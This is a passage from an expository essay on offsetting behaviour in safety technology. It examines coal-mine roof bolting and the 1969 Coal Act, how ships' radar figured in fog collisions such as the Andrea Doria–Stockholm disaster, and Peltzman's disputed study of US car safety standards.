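### Why the risk per hour did not fall

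Mark argues that bolts prevent roof falls only if a mine installs enough of them, which takes time and money. Operators tended to spend just enough to keep the risk at a level they found acceptable. Once bolts had made the roof stronger, operators could spend less on support and end up with the same risk as before. This resembles Wilde's thermostat, except that the operator sets the target, not the miner under the roof. Mark's argument is also open to Elvik's objection to Wilde, since Mark has no measure of acceptable risk apart from the death rate he is trying to explain.

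A 1950 account by Leon Kelly, a Bureau of Mines engineer, is direct evidence that some mines cut back on roof support. He described three mines that had reduced their support or failed to increase it when conditions changed. One began with four five-foot bolts in each row and switched to three four-foot bolts when these held, using 40 per cent less steel. About 6 per cent of the newly bolted roof collapsed, and the operator accepted this. Another went from three bolts a row to two because the roof usually stayed up long enough to get the coal out. At the third, the weak rock had thickened from two feet to five, but the mine kept using four-foot bolts, which could no longer reach the limestone above it. Kelly said that operators had at first been afraid of bolts and had followed the bolting pattern "religiously", but had later come to take bolts for granted.

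Kelly's examples are clear cases of offsetting behaviour, but they can explain few of the deaths in the mid-1950s. Thomas counted five deaths from failures of bolted roof in 1955, as many as in the previous seven years combined, but roof and face falls killed 217 people that year. A Bureau study in 1954 found that more than half of those who died in roof falls were between the last row of supports and the face. Bolts did not protect anyone there, and miners had taken this risk long before they had bolts.

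Thomas also blamed poor anchorage. As bolting spread, mines began to use it in rock too soft to grip an anchor well, so the same number of bolts could leave a weaker roof. One Tennessee mine gave up on bolts because the shale crumbled and loosened them.

Bolting's effect on the width of mine openings is harder to assess. The Bureau had promoted bolts partly as a way to widen rooms, and in 1954 an industry committee listed wider working places among their advantages. Wide spans make falls more likely. *Current trends in reducing ground fall accidents in US coal mines* (Mark, Pappas and Barczak, 2011) reports that more than two-thirds of roof falls happen at intersections, which make up much less than a third of the length of the passages. But shuttle cars had already led mines to widen their openings, and Mark gives no figures for how much more they widened them after bolting.

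Mechanisation had also begun before bolts and would have continued without them. A Bureau study in 1951 found that mechanised mining carried a considerably higher risk of roof falls than loading by hand, despite closer supervision. One reason was that the noise of the machines hid the sounds a roof makes before it falls. In the 1950s coal prices were falling, and the miners' union worked with the largest companies to raise wages, which gave mines a strong reason to replace workers with machines. Mark thinks bolts greatly sped up the switch to rubber-tyred haulage, so they were responsible for some of the added danger, but nobody has measured how much.

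*Engineers Attack the “No. One Killer” in Coal Mining* (2016), a history of the Bureau's campaign, agrees that companies traded safety for productivity and adds that they needed time to learn how to use bolts. It also points out that only larger mines used bolts, while small mines employed a growing share of miners. In 1968 mines with 15 or fewer employees accounted for 10 per cent of the hours worked underground but 31 per cent of roof-fall deaths, so their death rate was about four times that of larger mines. Excluding these small mines would lower that year's overall rate by 23 per cent. The growth of small mines could therefore have hidden a moderate improvement at larger mines, but not one as big as officials had expected.

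Drilling for bolts also created a new danger, silica dust, which scars the lungs. Roof rock averaged 31 per cent silica, and dry drilling could produce dust at up to 200 times the recommended limit, endangering the drillers and everyone downwind. Metal miners controlled the dust by drilling with water, but Thomas admitted that the Bureau had put dust control second while it was proving that bolts worked. By 1957 only 8 per cent of the mines that used bolts drilled with water, and nearly half relied on respirators alone. Mark thinks the dust must have added to lung disease, which counts of roof falls do not include.

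### The 1969 Coal Act

On 20 November 1968 an explosion at the Farmington mine killed 78 miners. Congress responded with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, which covered roofs as well as explosions. Every mine had to have a roof-control plan approved by the Bureau, whose inspectors could now enforce it. Strict guidelines covered the spacing and length of bolts and the width of openings, and the Act banned work under unsupported roof without temporary safety posts. In practice, the plans limited bolt spacing to five feet, according to *Rock doctor diagnoses roof bolting*, Mining Monthly's interview with Mark.

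Roof-fall deaths per million hours, calculated as in the table, fell from 0.42 in 1968 to 0.24 in 1971 and 0.10 in 1976. Mark and colleagues, who counted only underground bituminous mines, found that the death rate from falls of roof and coal stayed between about 0.6 and 1.0 from 1900 to 1968, then dropped to about 0.15 within eight years.

In *The Road to Zero* (2024), Mark reviewed the Bureau's reports on individual deaths to find out what had changed. Larger mines had 55 fatal roof falls in 1968. In 32 of them, someone had clearly broken a well-known safety rule, nearly always by working under unsupported roof. Another 12 were large collapses that killed 18 people. In all but one of those collapses, the bolts had been too short, too weak or too few. By 1975–76, a miner's chance of dying from a clear breach of the rules had fallen by about four-fifths, and the chance of dying while following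 them had halved.

New equipment does not explain most of this. The Bureau began requiring protective canopies on machines in 1972, but only half the machines that needed them had them by the end of 1974. Mines did increase the number of bolts they installed per ton of coal mined under bolts, from 0.23 in 1968 to at least 0.32 in 1973. Mark attributes most of the fall in deaths in which no rule was broken to heavier use of existing methods, such as closer bolting. His figures are good evidence that bolts could have saved many more lives in the 1950s if mines had used enough of them. The limits on width may also have helped, but he does not measure their effect. The largest gain came from keeping people out from under unsupported roof, a danger that bolts had not created.

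The law's share of the improvement is less certain. Deaths per hour fell by 22 per cent in 1969, before the Act was in force, and in 1970 inspectors in two districts made only about a quarter of the required inspections. Mining Monthly reports Mark's view that the industry regulated itself once its idea of acceptable risk had changed. But companies knew during 1969 that Congress was preparing a law, and the government had promised five times as many spot inspections, so they may have been getting ready for enforcement. *Engineers Attack the “No. One Killer” in Coal Mining* dates the decline from 1965, when small mines stopped expanding and companies were still learning to use bolts. The Act covered the whole country at once, so there are no unregulated mines for comparison.

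### From stricter rules to zero deaths

Setting the safety posts was itself risky, because someone had to stand under unsupported roof to do it. In 1975–76, nine people at larger mines died while setting temporary supports before bolting. Manufacturers solved this by fitting bolting machines with a support that the operator could raise from a protected position. West Virginia required these supports in 1981 and the federal government did in 1988. Within two years, nearly every bolting machine in the country had one.

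From the early 1970s miners could also fix bolts with fast-setting resin, which holds in rock too soft for a mechanical anchor. By 1991 two-thirds of the bolts sold in the United States used resin, but Mark found that large collapses were killing people at about the same rate in the late 1990s as 20 years earlier. Many of these deaths happened while miners were removing the pillars of coal that held up the roof. Safer ways of doing this, along with long, flexible cable bolts, later helped reduce these deaths. Between 2005 and 2013 yearly use of cable bolts rose from about one million to more than four million, and reported large roof falls dropped by 70 per cent while output hardly changed.

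Remote-controlled cutting machines, which arrived in the late 1970s, repeated part of the roof bolt's history. Because the operator no longer had to sit at the face, mines could cut 40 feet, twice the standard depth, before stopping to bolt the roof. At first, mines that did this seem to have had more deaths under unsupported roof. By the late 1990s their record was no worse than other mines', and many roof-control plans required miners to keep two rows of bolts between themselves and the bare roof.

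2016 was the first year in which no one died in a roof fall in an American bituminous mine, and no one did in 2018, 2019 or 2020 either. The next such death was in 2021, when the operator of a remote-controlled machine stood four feet beyond the last row of bolts while making an unapproved 60-foot cut.

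## Ship's radar and speed in fog

Ships first carried radar during the Second World War, and merchant ships adopted it soon afterwards. A radar set sends out pulses of radio waves from a rotating aerial and times the echoes, so an officer can detect another ship several miles away when fog hides even the bow of his own. A captain could use this warning to keep well clear of other ships, or to keep up his speed where he would otherwise have slowed down. The American naval officer Taussig (1949), in *Radar, Collisions, and the Rules of the Road*, wrote that some twenty collisions had already followed the first enthusiasm for radar, including two in which both ships had it.

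### What the screen showed

The usual display put the observer's ship at the centre and showed other objects as bright spots. A spot showed an object's distance and direction from the observer, but not its course or speed. Taussig put the resolution of an average set at four to five degrees, so two ships closer together than that could appear as one. Waves and rain produced clutter that hid nearby echoes, and a low wooden barge might not show up at all. On the USS Corduba, each blast of the steam fog signal blurred the screen, and the set was of little use within about 1,500 yards.

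To find out where another ship was going, an officer had to plot its position several times. Suppose a ship steaming north at 22 knots (nautical miles an hour) picks up an echo 10.2 miles away, 11° to the right of its bow. Six minutes later the echo is 6.2 miles away at 15°. The officer marks both positions on a sheet with his own ship at the centre and draws a line through them. The extended line passes about one mile to the right of the centre, and the echo will reach the point on it nearest the centre in another nine minutes. This point is called the closest point of approach, and its distance from the centre is how close the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed.

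The line shows the other ship's movement relative to the observer, who has moved 2.2 miles north. Correcting for that movement gives the other ship's real course and speed, here about 18 knots on a heading that slants towards the observer's track. An error of only 2° in the second bearing changes the predicted passing distance by about half a mile.

A radar plot also cannot show that another ship is about to turn. In 1948, in fog off Virginia, the Corduba took two readings of another ship's echo, eight minutes apart. The bearing was the same and the range had fallen from 8,800 yards to 4,000, which meant that the ships were on course to collide. She turned 20° and slowed to 4 knots, but took no more readings of that echo. The other ship also turned, to look for an anchorage, and hit the Corduba eight minutes later.

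### Full speed in fog

The law required a moderate speed in fog, which courts took to mean that a ship should be able to stop within half the distance its crew could see. An engineer with 35 years in the steamship industry wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that in some 200 Atlantic crossings he could not remember his liner once slowing down for fog in the open sea. Engineers stood by to reverse the engines, but the propellers kept turning as fast as before. He estimated that the ship would travel three or four miles before the engines were running astern, so full speed would have been legal only if the crew could see at least six miles.

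He blamed the schedules, which companies based on a ship's approximate top speed. A captain therefore could not make up lost time, and every hour's delay cost thousands of dollars in idle dockers and fuel barges. Company officials accepted a storm as an excuse for arriving late, but if a captain mentioned fog, they pointed to the other ships that had docked on time.

The same engineer denied that radar had made liners any faster, which weakens what otherwise looks like a strong case of offsetting behaviour. Most of his crossings were before radar, and the Queen Mary and the Normandie had kept to 30-knot schedules without it. Radar could not speed up a liner that already didn't slow down for fog. He did think that captains trusted radar too much, but their speed alone does not prove it.

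### 25 July 1956

The Italian liner Andrea Doria was approaching New York from the east that evening in thick fog. According to Professional Mariner, her captain, Piero Calamai, had closed the watertight doors and slowed from 23 knots to 21.8. She was due to dock the next morning, and the engineer calculated that she needed 22.5 knots to be on time. The Swedish liner Stockholm had left New York that day and was heading east at 18 knots under a bright moon, with her third officer, Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen, in charge of the bridge.

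Shipping companies had agreed on separate lanes for eastbound and westbound ships, 20 miles apart, but the lanes were voluntary and neither ship's owner had signed the agreement. The Stockholm took the northern route, against the westbound traffic, to save time and fuel.

The two ships were closing at about 40 knots, or a mile every 90 seconds. At that speed, ships 17 miles apart meet in 25.5 minutes (17 ÷ 40 × 60). Published times differ by several minutes, so the times in the table are calculated backwards from a collision at 11:09 p.m., using the distances in Professional Mariner's account.

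| Time (approximate) | Miles apart | Minutes left | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:43 | 17 | 25.5 | The Andrea Doria detects an echo 4° to starboard (right) |
| 10:51 | 12 | 18 | The Stockholm detects an echo slightly to port (left) |
| 11:03 | 4 | 6 | Neither ship has seen the other or changed course to avoid her |
| 11:06 | 2 | 3 | The Andrea Doria turns 4° to port; the Stockholm's lookout reports lights, and she turns 20° to starboard |
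| 11:07 | 1.5 | 2.25 | The Andrea Doria's lookout reports lights to starboard |
| 11:09 | 0 | 0 | Collision, after the Andrea Doria has turned hard to port and the Stockholm hard to starboard |

Calamai expected the ships to pass starboard to starboard, about a mile apart, because the echo's bearing was drifting slowly to the right. According to VMSS's *Disaster at Sea*, Carstens plotted the other ship's range and bearing three times and expected the ships to pass port to port, half to three-quarters of a mile apart. His captain had ordered him to keep at least a mile from other ships, but he decided to wait to see the other ship's lights before turning away. According to PBS, he seems never to have considered that he might be sailing into a fogbank.

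Each ship then turned to widen the gap on the side where its officers expected the other to pass. Calamai's first turn was so small that the Stockholm's officers could hardly have noticed it on radar. According to Time's *Sequels the Italian Story*, he testified that his third officer saw a glow only when the Stockholm was about a mile away, and that less than a minute later he himself saw the Stockholm turning towards him. He ordered the rudder hard to port, which exposed the side of his ship to the Stockholm's bow.

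The collision killed 46 people on the Andrea Doria and five on the Stockholm. The Andrea Doria tilted by about 20° almost at once and sank the next morning. Its fuel tanks were nearly empty, and the crew had not filled them with seawater to keep the ship stable, because pumping it out in New York would have cost time and money. The tilt made half of its lifeboats unusable, but other ships arrived in time to save nearly everyone who had survived the impact.

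### Rival explanations

No court decided who was to blame. F. J. Wylie, a retired Royal Navy captain who reviewed many radar collisions, says the case was withdrawn from the New York court after the deck officers had given evidence (*Journal of Navigation*). The owners had settled. The US Coast Guard made no report because the ships had collided in international waters, and Italy never published the results of its inquiry, according to Armada (2012), a Spanish navy journal.

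The companies had contradicted each other on basic facts. Time's *Sequels in Disaster's Wake* reports the Swedish claim that the Andrea Doria had been going too fast and suddenly veered across the Stockholm's path. The Italian Line replied that the night was dark and foggy, that the Andrea Doria's radar had shown the Stockholm passing clear to starboard, and that the Andrea Doria had turned to port to give the other ship more room.

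The journalist Alvin Moscow published the first substantial account, *Collision Course*, in 1959, and it left many readers blaming the Andrea Doria. John Carrothers, a marine engineer, argued that Carstens had misread his radar, believing the screen covered 15 miles when it covered five. An echo he took to be 12 miles away would then have been four miles away, and he would have had six minutes instead of 18. PBS's *The Crash of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm* presents this theory as the only explanation that fits the testimony.

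The theory explains why Carstens was in no hurry. But on the wrong scale the echo would also have appeared to approach at about 120 knots, three times the true closing speed, and even a rough plot against the clock should have revealed this. The theory can therefore be right only if Carstens did not plot as he said he did, or did not notice that the speed was impossible.

In *Collisions and Their Causes*, Richard Cahill gives a simpler explanation, which *Professional Mariner* considers the closest to the facts. He thinks the Andrea Doria was slightly to starboard of the Stockholm, not to port, and that the Stockholm began her fatal turn before anyone on board had seen the other ship. The Stockholm's radar measured bearings from the ship's bow, and the helmsman tended to let the bow swing. If the bow was 3° off course when Carstens took a reading, his bearing was wrong by 3° unless he corrected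 for the swing.

Errors in 1950s radar bearings were large enough to put a ship on the wrong side. *What other seafaring and maritime disasters interest you*, an online forum discussion, quotes a recent analysis by the systems engineer Samuel Halpern, who cites a rescue ship captain's estimate that these bearings were uncertain by four to five degrees. At 12 miles, an error of 4° is about 0.8 miles to one side, more than the whole passing distance that Carstens had calculated.

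Halpern's 47-page study uses the headings that the ships' course recorders traced on paper. *SS Andrea Doria*, a summary published by IMarEST, an institute of marine engineers, notes that the Stockholm turned only 13° in the last 30 seconds before the collision, despite the order for hard starboard. It emphasizes the Stockholm's choice of route, which went against official advice.

Cahill's explanation is the most plausible because it needs only ordinary equipment errors and two officers who believed what they saw. It also makes the accident weaker evidence of offsetting behaviour, because Carstens thought the night was clear and so was not relying on radar to justify his speed in fog. Calamai was probably going faster than was safe, but captains had done that before radar. Radar contributed mainly by giving the officers on the two ships different pictures of the same approach, which they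 then acted on.

### Ships that turned into a collision

Sailors began to call such accidents "radar-assisted collisions", meaning collisions caused by how officers used radar information. *Why is There This Urge to Pass ‘Close To’?*, an article in the *Journal of Navigation*, describes the 1956 collision as one of the first to make navigators aware of the problem.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow noted that many ships that collided had been on course to pass each other safely until one of them turned. He argued that officers with incomplete information form a picture of the situation and then interpret new evidence to fit it. In 1978 the captain of the US Coast Guard cutter Cuyahoga mistook an approaching freighter for a small vessel going the same way. He thought he was overtaking it, so he wasn't surprised that the distance between them was closing quickly.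 He turned left across the freighter's bow, and 11 of his crew died in the collision.

Perrow also thought safety devices often let the people in charge run a system faster or in worse weather. He placed much of the responsibility on the organisation of shipping, where owners reward punctuality and the crew bear most of the danger.

Wylie worked through a typical case in *Professional Notes, Notebook and Progress*. Ship A is heading west at 10 knots. Ship B, heading roughly the opposite way at 7.5 knots, detects her 15.4 miles away and about 10° to port. B's officer decides to pass port to port and turns 5° to starboard to make more room. When this does not seem enough, he turns another 5°, then 5° more, then 10°. After 54 minutes the ships are 0.7 miles apart. B turns hard to starboard, and A rams her. If B had kept her original course and speed, the ships would have passed 1.6 miles apart.

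B's officer misread the situation because he measured A's direction from his own bow. Each time he turned right, A appeared further to the left, which looked like progress. The compass bearing, which does not depend on the ship's heading, moved only from 107.5° to 109.5° in the first 18 minutes, while the range fell by five miles. A nearly steady compass bearing and a falling range are the classic warning of a collision. Meanwhile, A's officer saw B's bearing move slowly in the direction he expected and carried on.

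Wylie called this a cumulative turn and found it in three of 16 well-documented fog collisions that he reviewed in the early 1960s. Both ships were using radar in 11 of the collisions, and one ship was using it in the other five. Nearly half the ships kept full or almost full speed until the collision or just before it. Only one or two kept even a simple timed record of ranges and bearings. Eight ships made a large turn at the last minute. One unnamed pair in his table matches the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm. The pair were passenger ships closing at 39 knots that first detected each other at 17 and 12 miles.

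He proposed a rule of thumb for when a captain had to be ready to act. A large ship on a collision course needed up to about a mile to avoid another by turning or reversing, which he rounded up to 1.5 miles for safety. An officer also needed at least three minutes to work out what the other ship was doing, and at a closing speed of 30 knots the ships would come another 1.5 miles closer in that time. The critical range was therefore about three miles, or in general a tenth of the closing speed in knots. For the 1956 collision this gives four miles, and the ships were already closer than that before either turned to avoid the other.

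### Did radar reduce collisions?

Wylie wrote that every ship in his review had behaved in a way that would have been "highly improbable without radar". This conflicts with the engineer's memory that liners had always raced through fog. The two men may have been describing different kinds of ships. Wylie's 16 cases were mostly cargo ships and tankers, whose captains may have slowed down in fog before they had radar. Neither man compared ships' speeds in fog before and after radar, which would settle the matter.

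Collision records alone cannot show whether radar made ships safer, because they leave out ships that used radar to avoid a collision. Wylie's 11 cases therefore do not show that two ships with radar were in more danger than two without. A fair test would compare the number of collisions with the number of times ships met in fog.

Traffic growth makes the raw totals even harder to interpret. If the number of ships in a stretch of water doubles, the number of pairs that could meet roughly quadruples. Collisions could then double even if the risk at each meeting halved. Routes also affect the totals, because ships in separate lanes meet head-on less often.

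Ships also became bigger. According to Wylie's figures, an 18,000-ton tanker doing 15 knots travelled three miles after stopping its engines, while a 65,000-ton tanker doing 17 knots took an hour to stop and travelled six miles. With engines running full astern, each stopped in about a mile, and the larger ship turned surprisingly well. It was therefore more dangerous for a larger ship to delay slowing down, but not every emergency manoeuvre was harder.

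Professional Mariner cites statistics collected by the navigation scholar A. N. Cockcroft on 494 collisions in restricted visibility. Of these, 75 per cent were between ships meeting each other and 20 per cent were between ships whose paths crossed. The figures do not give a collision rate or separate ships that had radar from those that did not.

Nobody knows how many collisions radar would have prevented if captains had kept their old speeds and passing distances, so the share of its safety benefit that riskier sailing offset is also unknown. Wylie's cases are good evidence that some crews wasted the warning radar gave them, but many more may have used it well.

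### New rules and separate lanes

The international collision rules in force in 1956 made no special provision for ships with radar. A conference in 1960 added an annex of advice on using radar, including a warning against making a series of small course changes. Sieg (2018), in *Remembering the Andrea Doria*, credits the 1956 disaster with making compulsory radar training more systematic and widespread.

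The rules adopted in 1972, which came into force in 1977, made radar part of the main text. Rule 6 requires a safe speed at all times and lists what a crew must consider, including visibility, traffic, stopping distance and the limitations of the radar. Rule 7 requires crews to plot echoes or observe them as systematically, and forbids assumptions based on "scanty radar information". If the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not change appreciably, the crew must assume a risk of collision. Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be made early and be large enough for the other ship to notice.

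Rule 19 applies when ships cannot see each other. Neither has the right of way, so both must act in good time if a close encounter is developing. A ship should, as far as possible, avoid turning to port for a ship ahead unless it is overtaking that ship. This would have ruled out Calamai's first turn. A ship that hears a fog signal ahead, or cannot avoid a close encounter with a ship ahead, must slow to the slowest speed at which it can still steer, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision.

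Rule 6 requires a "safe" speed, without setting a limit or repeating the old formula that a ship should be able to stop within half the visible distance. A captain can therefore treat good radar as one reason to go faster, provided he also allows for what it may miss. This is realistic, because in thick fog a large ship would lose steering before it was slow enough to stop within the visible distance. The rule is also hard to enforce, because what counts as "safe" depends on the captain's judgement.

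Traffic separation depended less on that judgement. In 1967 the Dover Strait got a scheme of one-way lanes, voluntary at first, and the 1972 rules later made it compulsory to follow such lanes properly. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, counts 60 collisions in the strait from 1956 to 1960 and 16 over a similar period twenty years later. Shore stations also began to watch the strait by radar in the 1970s, so the lanes may not account for the whole fall. But they removed many of the head-on meetings that Cockcroft found to be the most common source of collisions in poor visibility, and crews could not easily cancel that benefit by trusting their radar more.

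### Automatic plotting and the Wahkuna

Later radar sets included an automatic radar plotting aid, which tracks each echo and displays its course, speed and closest point of approach. This solved the problem of officers not plotting, but officers could trust the precise-looking figures too much.

On 28 May 2003 the 277-metre container ship P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci was going down the English Channel at 25 knots in fog so thick that the crew could not see the bow from the bridge. The British Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the collision between the container ship* (2003) describes the ship's collision with the Wahkuna, a yacht with five people on board. The ship's master detected the yacht at five to six miles and estimated that it would cross 0.8 miles ahead. He was content with that distance, but at their actual courses and speeds the two vessels would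 have come within 0.2 to 0.3 miles of each other.

The yacht's skipper looked at his radar and wrongly concluded that the ship was about to hit him. He slowed almost to a stop, which put him in its path. He then judged by eye that the ship would pass 1.5 miles ahead. His radar could have calculated the distance, but nobody on board knew how to use that function.

On the Vespucci, the plotting aid now predicted that the yacht would pass 0.2 miles to port. The master was worried enough to switch from autopilot to manual steering, but he did not turn or slow down. The ship tore off the first three metres of the yacht's hull and continued, and her crew did not know they had hit anything. The yacht's emergency beacon failed because its battery was corroded, so the five people aboard spent five and a half hours in a liferaft before a ferry saw their flare.

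The performance standard for the equipment allowed an error of up to 0.7 miles in the predicted passing distance for a crossing ship, even after three minutes of tracking, so a reading of 0.2 miles could mean a collision. An error was more likely that day because the yacht was slow and changing speed, while the ship was fast. The plotting aid was also using the ship's speed over the seabed, taken from satellite navigation, instead of her speed through the water, in a tidal current of about two knots.

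Because of the ship's speed, the master had less than five minutes to discover the mistake after the yacht slowed. The ship needed 2.4 miles to stop, more than the distance to the yacht. At slow ahead she could have stopped in 0.3 miles. Investigators thought fatigue had probably contributed too, since the master had been on the bridge for 14 hours.

French coastal radar recorded 19 other ships in the area during the fog, and only one slowed down because of it. The Vespucci's schedule assumed an average of 24.1 knots and normally allowed no time for bad weather, although her managers said they would have supported the master if he had arrived late. Their instructions told him to keep at least a mile from other ships in open sea.

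Instructors on ship simulators also told the Branch that many of the officers they trained placed unwarranted confidence in radar when approaching ports or in confined waters. The Branch inferred that officers were probably prepared to go faster in fog with radar than in clear weather without it. If true, this is an extreme form of offsetting behaviour. However, the inference rests on instructors' impressions, and officers may be bolder in a simulator than at sea because a simulated collision hurts nobody.

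The people most at risk when a large ship's crew trusts its radar are often in small boats that radar detects poorly. The yacht sank, while the Vespucci was undamaged. An official British notice on fog, which the Branch attached to its report, describes a container ship that went through the Dover Strait at 18 knots in very thick fog and badly damaged a trawler that had not appeared on either of the ship's radars.

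### Electronic charts

Electronic charts have also taken over the task of plotting the ship's position, which officers used to do by hand. They update the position continuously and can sound an alarm if the ship is heading for shallow water. In 2013 the tanker Ovit followed a planned route over a sandbank in the Dover Strait and ran aground. The chart system's audible alarm was not working, and the officer on watch took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

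British and Danish accident investigators interviewed and watched officers on working ships for a joint study of these charts, published in 2021. Officers greatly valued seeing their position in real time, and the charts reduced their workload. But many used only the basic functions, and officers often silenced or ignored the automatic warnings because they found them distracting or unhelpful. The study gives good reason to expect less attentive navigation on some ships, but it was not designed to measure whether groundings had become more or less common.

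Ships with modern equipment still collide in poor visibility. On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong, travelling at about 16 knots, hit the Stena Immaculate, a tanker anchored off the Humber estuary in England. One of the Solong's crew went missing and is presumed dead. In interim findings published that April, British investigators reported visibility of between a quarter of a mile and two miles, and said that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Those findings did not establish whether confidence in radar or any other aid explained the Solong's speed.

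## Peltzman's study of American car safety standards and the replies to it

In the mid to late 1960s the United States government required several safety devices in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they included seat belts for every occupant, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. Engineering studies implied that without these devices 20 per cent more people would die on the roads each year. Sam Peltzman compared that prediction with recorded deaths and concluded in 1975 that the standards had not reduced highway deaths.

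Lester Lave and W. E. Weber had already raised the idea behind Peltzman's article, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, in a 1970 cost-benefit analysis of car safety features. In *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, Keeler (1993) names them as the first economists to question whether safer cars would save as many lives as expected, and says Peltzman worked out the argument in full.

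### Trading safety for speed

The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* turns Peltzman's trade-off between safety and "driving intensity" into a small model. The driver's risk of an accident, r, runs from 0 to 1. Driving intensity, i, equals S × r, where S stands for the car's safety features. The driver chooses the r that maximizes satisfaction, defined as (1 − r) × i.

If S is 1, the best choice is a risk of 0.5 and an intensity of 0.5. These risks are unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple. If a new car doubles S, the driver can get twice the intensity for the same risk, and the best choice becomes an intensity of 1 at a risk of 0.5. The driver is as likely to crash as before. An engineer who expected people to drive as before would have predicted that risk would halve to 0.25. None of that reduction occurs, so the offset share is 1.

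This complete offset comes from the formula for satisfaction. Replacing i with S × r gives S × r × (1 − r), and S multiplies every option equally, so it doesn't change which risk is best. If instead each extra unit of intensity is worth less to the driver than the last, satisfaction might be (1 − r) × i/(1 + i). Doubling S then lowers the chosen risk from 0.41 to 0.37, and the offset share is 0.77.

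The theory's more distinctive prediction is that deaths will shift from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts and padding do not protect. Suppose pedestrians and cyclists are a fifth of those killed, which was about the American share in 2018, and safety devices cut the risk to occupants by 20 per cent at any given driving intensity. If drivers respond with 19 per cent more intensity, occupants face 0.8 × 1.19 = 0.95 of their old risk, while pedestrians and cyclists face 1.19 times theirs. Total deaths stay the same, because 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 1.19 = 1.00. Crashes rise by 19 per cent, though each is less likely to kill someone in the car.

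### The projection

To test the theory, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. He took national death rates for 1947 to 1965 and fitted an equation relating them to income, the cost of an accident, alcohol, the proportion of young people, speed and a steady trend. He then entered the actual values of these variables for the following years and compared the predicted death rates with the real ones. In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a 2016 interview, he recalled giving the calculation to a research assistant, who could find no benefit from the standards.

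Some of the variables are hard to interpret. People with higher incomes can afford safer cars, but they may also buy faster ones or take more chances to save time. Including speed is a problem because, if belts led people to drive faster, the higher speeds would raise the predicted death rate as well as the actual one, and comparing the two would miss part of the offsetting behaviour that Peltzman was looking for. Keeler later used legal speed limits instead, because governments set them rather than drivers.

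Peltzman found that total deaths were about as high as the equation predicted. The yearly national figures suggested that the standards had saved some car occupants, but that there had been more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) describes the result for drivers as a near balance between more accidents and less harm in each one. Peltzman also compared death rates across states, but this comparison did not show pedestrians dying in place of car occupants, so his evidence for that shift came only from the yearly figures.

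The claim of a complete offset depends on total deaths. Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the finding Peltzman said he was most confident in, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The engineering studies' figure of 20 per cent means 120 deaths without the devices for every 100 with them, so the devices should have cut deaths by 16.7 per cent. Peltzman found a cut of about zero, so the offset share is about 1.

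That figure is very sensitive to errors in the prediction. If the death rate without standards would have been 5 per cent higher than the equation predicted, the standards cut deaths by 4.8 per cent and the offset share was 0.71. If it would have been 10 per cent higher, the share was 0.45, and if 5 per cent lower, the share was 1.32. A small mistake about the trend can cause errors of this size. For example, if the equation had the death rate falling by 4 per cent a year when it would really have fallen by 3, the prediction would be 7 per cent too low after seven years, and the offset share would be 0.58.

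Peltzman's "offset" combined drivers' reactions with the safety that people would have bought without a federal law, so even an accurate prediction would not have proved that people drove more dangerously. Some states had already required belts, for example, and a life saved by a belt that a car would have had anyway is not an effect of the federal standard.

Many people also did not wear their seat belts. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put belt use at only 19 per cent in 1985. If the engineering studies assumed higher use, they overstated how much the standards would improve safety, and low belt use rather than faster driving explains part of the missing benefit.

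Peltzman was more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a companion study for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published that December. He described the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers. His data support this better than the much stronger claim of a complete offset.

### Nineteen years of data

The study quickly became well known. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, mentions a June 1975 Business Week article that focused heavily on his work. Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) contains H. C. Joksch's detailed attack on the statistics and Peltzman's answer.

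Joksch objected that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with one another, and that he had left out important factors. When Joksch reconstructed the yearly equations, he found them unstable and considered them useless for prediction. The state comparisons and the yearly figures gave conflicting results for important factors, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accident rates. Joksch also built his own trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models can mislead.

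The instability is not surprising, because Peltzman estimated a constant and the effects of six variables using 19 yearly observations from before the standards. Several of these variables changed steadily after the war. If incomes and speeds both rise every year, a researcher can attribute a change in deaths to either one, and the equation will fit the past about equally well. Once the two stop moving together, each version predicts a different number of deaths.

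A model's close fit to past data is also weak evidence that it is right. In a chapter on the Science Serving Society website, Leonard Evans examined deaths per distance travelled in 12 industrialised countries from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Rates fell by 4 to 10 per cent a year, and a constant percentage decline explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in every country. Almost any variable that moves steadily in one direction will therefore appear to explain these rates well.

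The form of the equation and the choice of years can also change the answer. Federal statistics show 8.82 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1947, 5.06 in 1960, 5.30 in 1965 and 4.33 in 1972. The table compares the actual 1972 rate with three simple extensions of the trend before the standards.

| Trend extended to 1972 | Predicted rate | Actual rate compared with prediction | Implied offset share |
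|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–65, same amount each year | 3.93 | 10% higher | about 1.6 |
| 1947–65, same percentage each year | 4.35 | about equal | about 1 |
| 1960–65, same percentage each year | 5.66 | 23% lower | about −0.4 |

Depending on which trend line is used for comparison, the standards made roads more dangerous, did nothing, or saved even more lives than the engineers had predicted. Peltzman's equation was better than any of these lines because he tried to explain why the death rate rose in the early 1960s instead of just extending the rise. One explanation was that there were more young drivers. His prediction therefore depended on how much of the rise he attributed to them, and Joksch found that this was one of the points on which Peltzman's account did not match the accident records.

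More years of national data would not have solved the problem. Like the 1969 Coal Act, the standards applied to the whole country, so there was no unregulated area for comparison. They also covered only new cars, which replaced old ones gradually, so any benefit would have arrived slowly and looked much like a change in the trend.

### Other data and other answers

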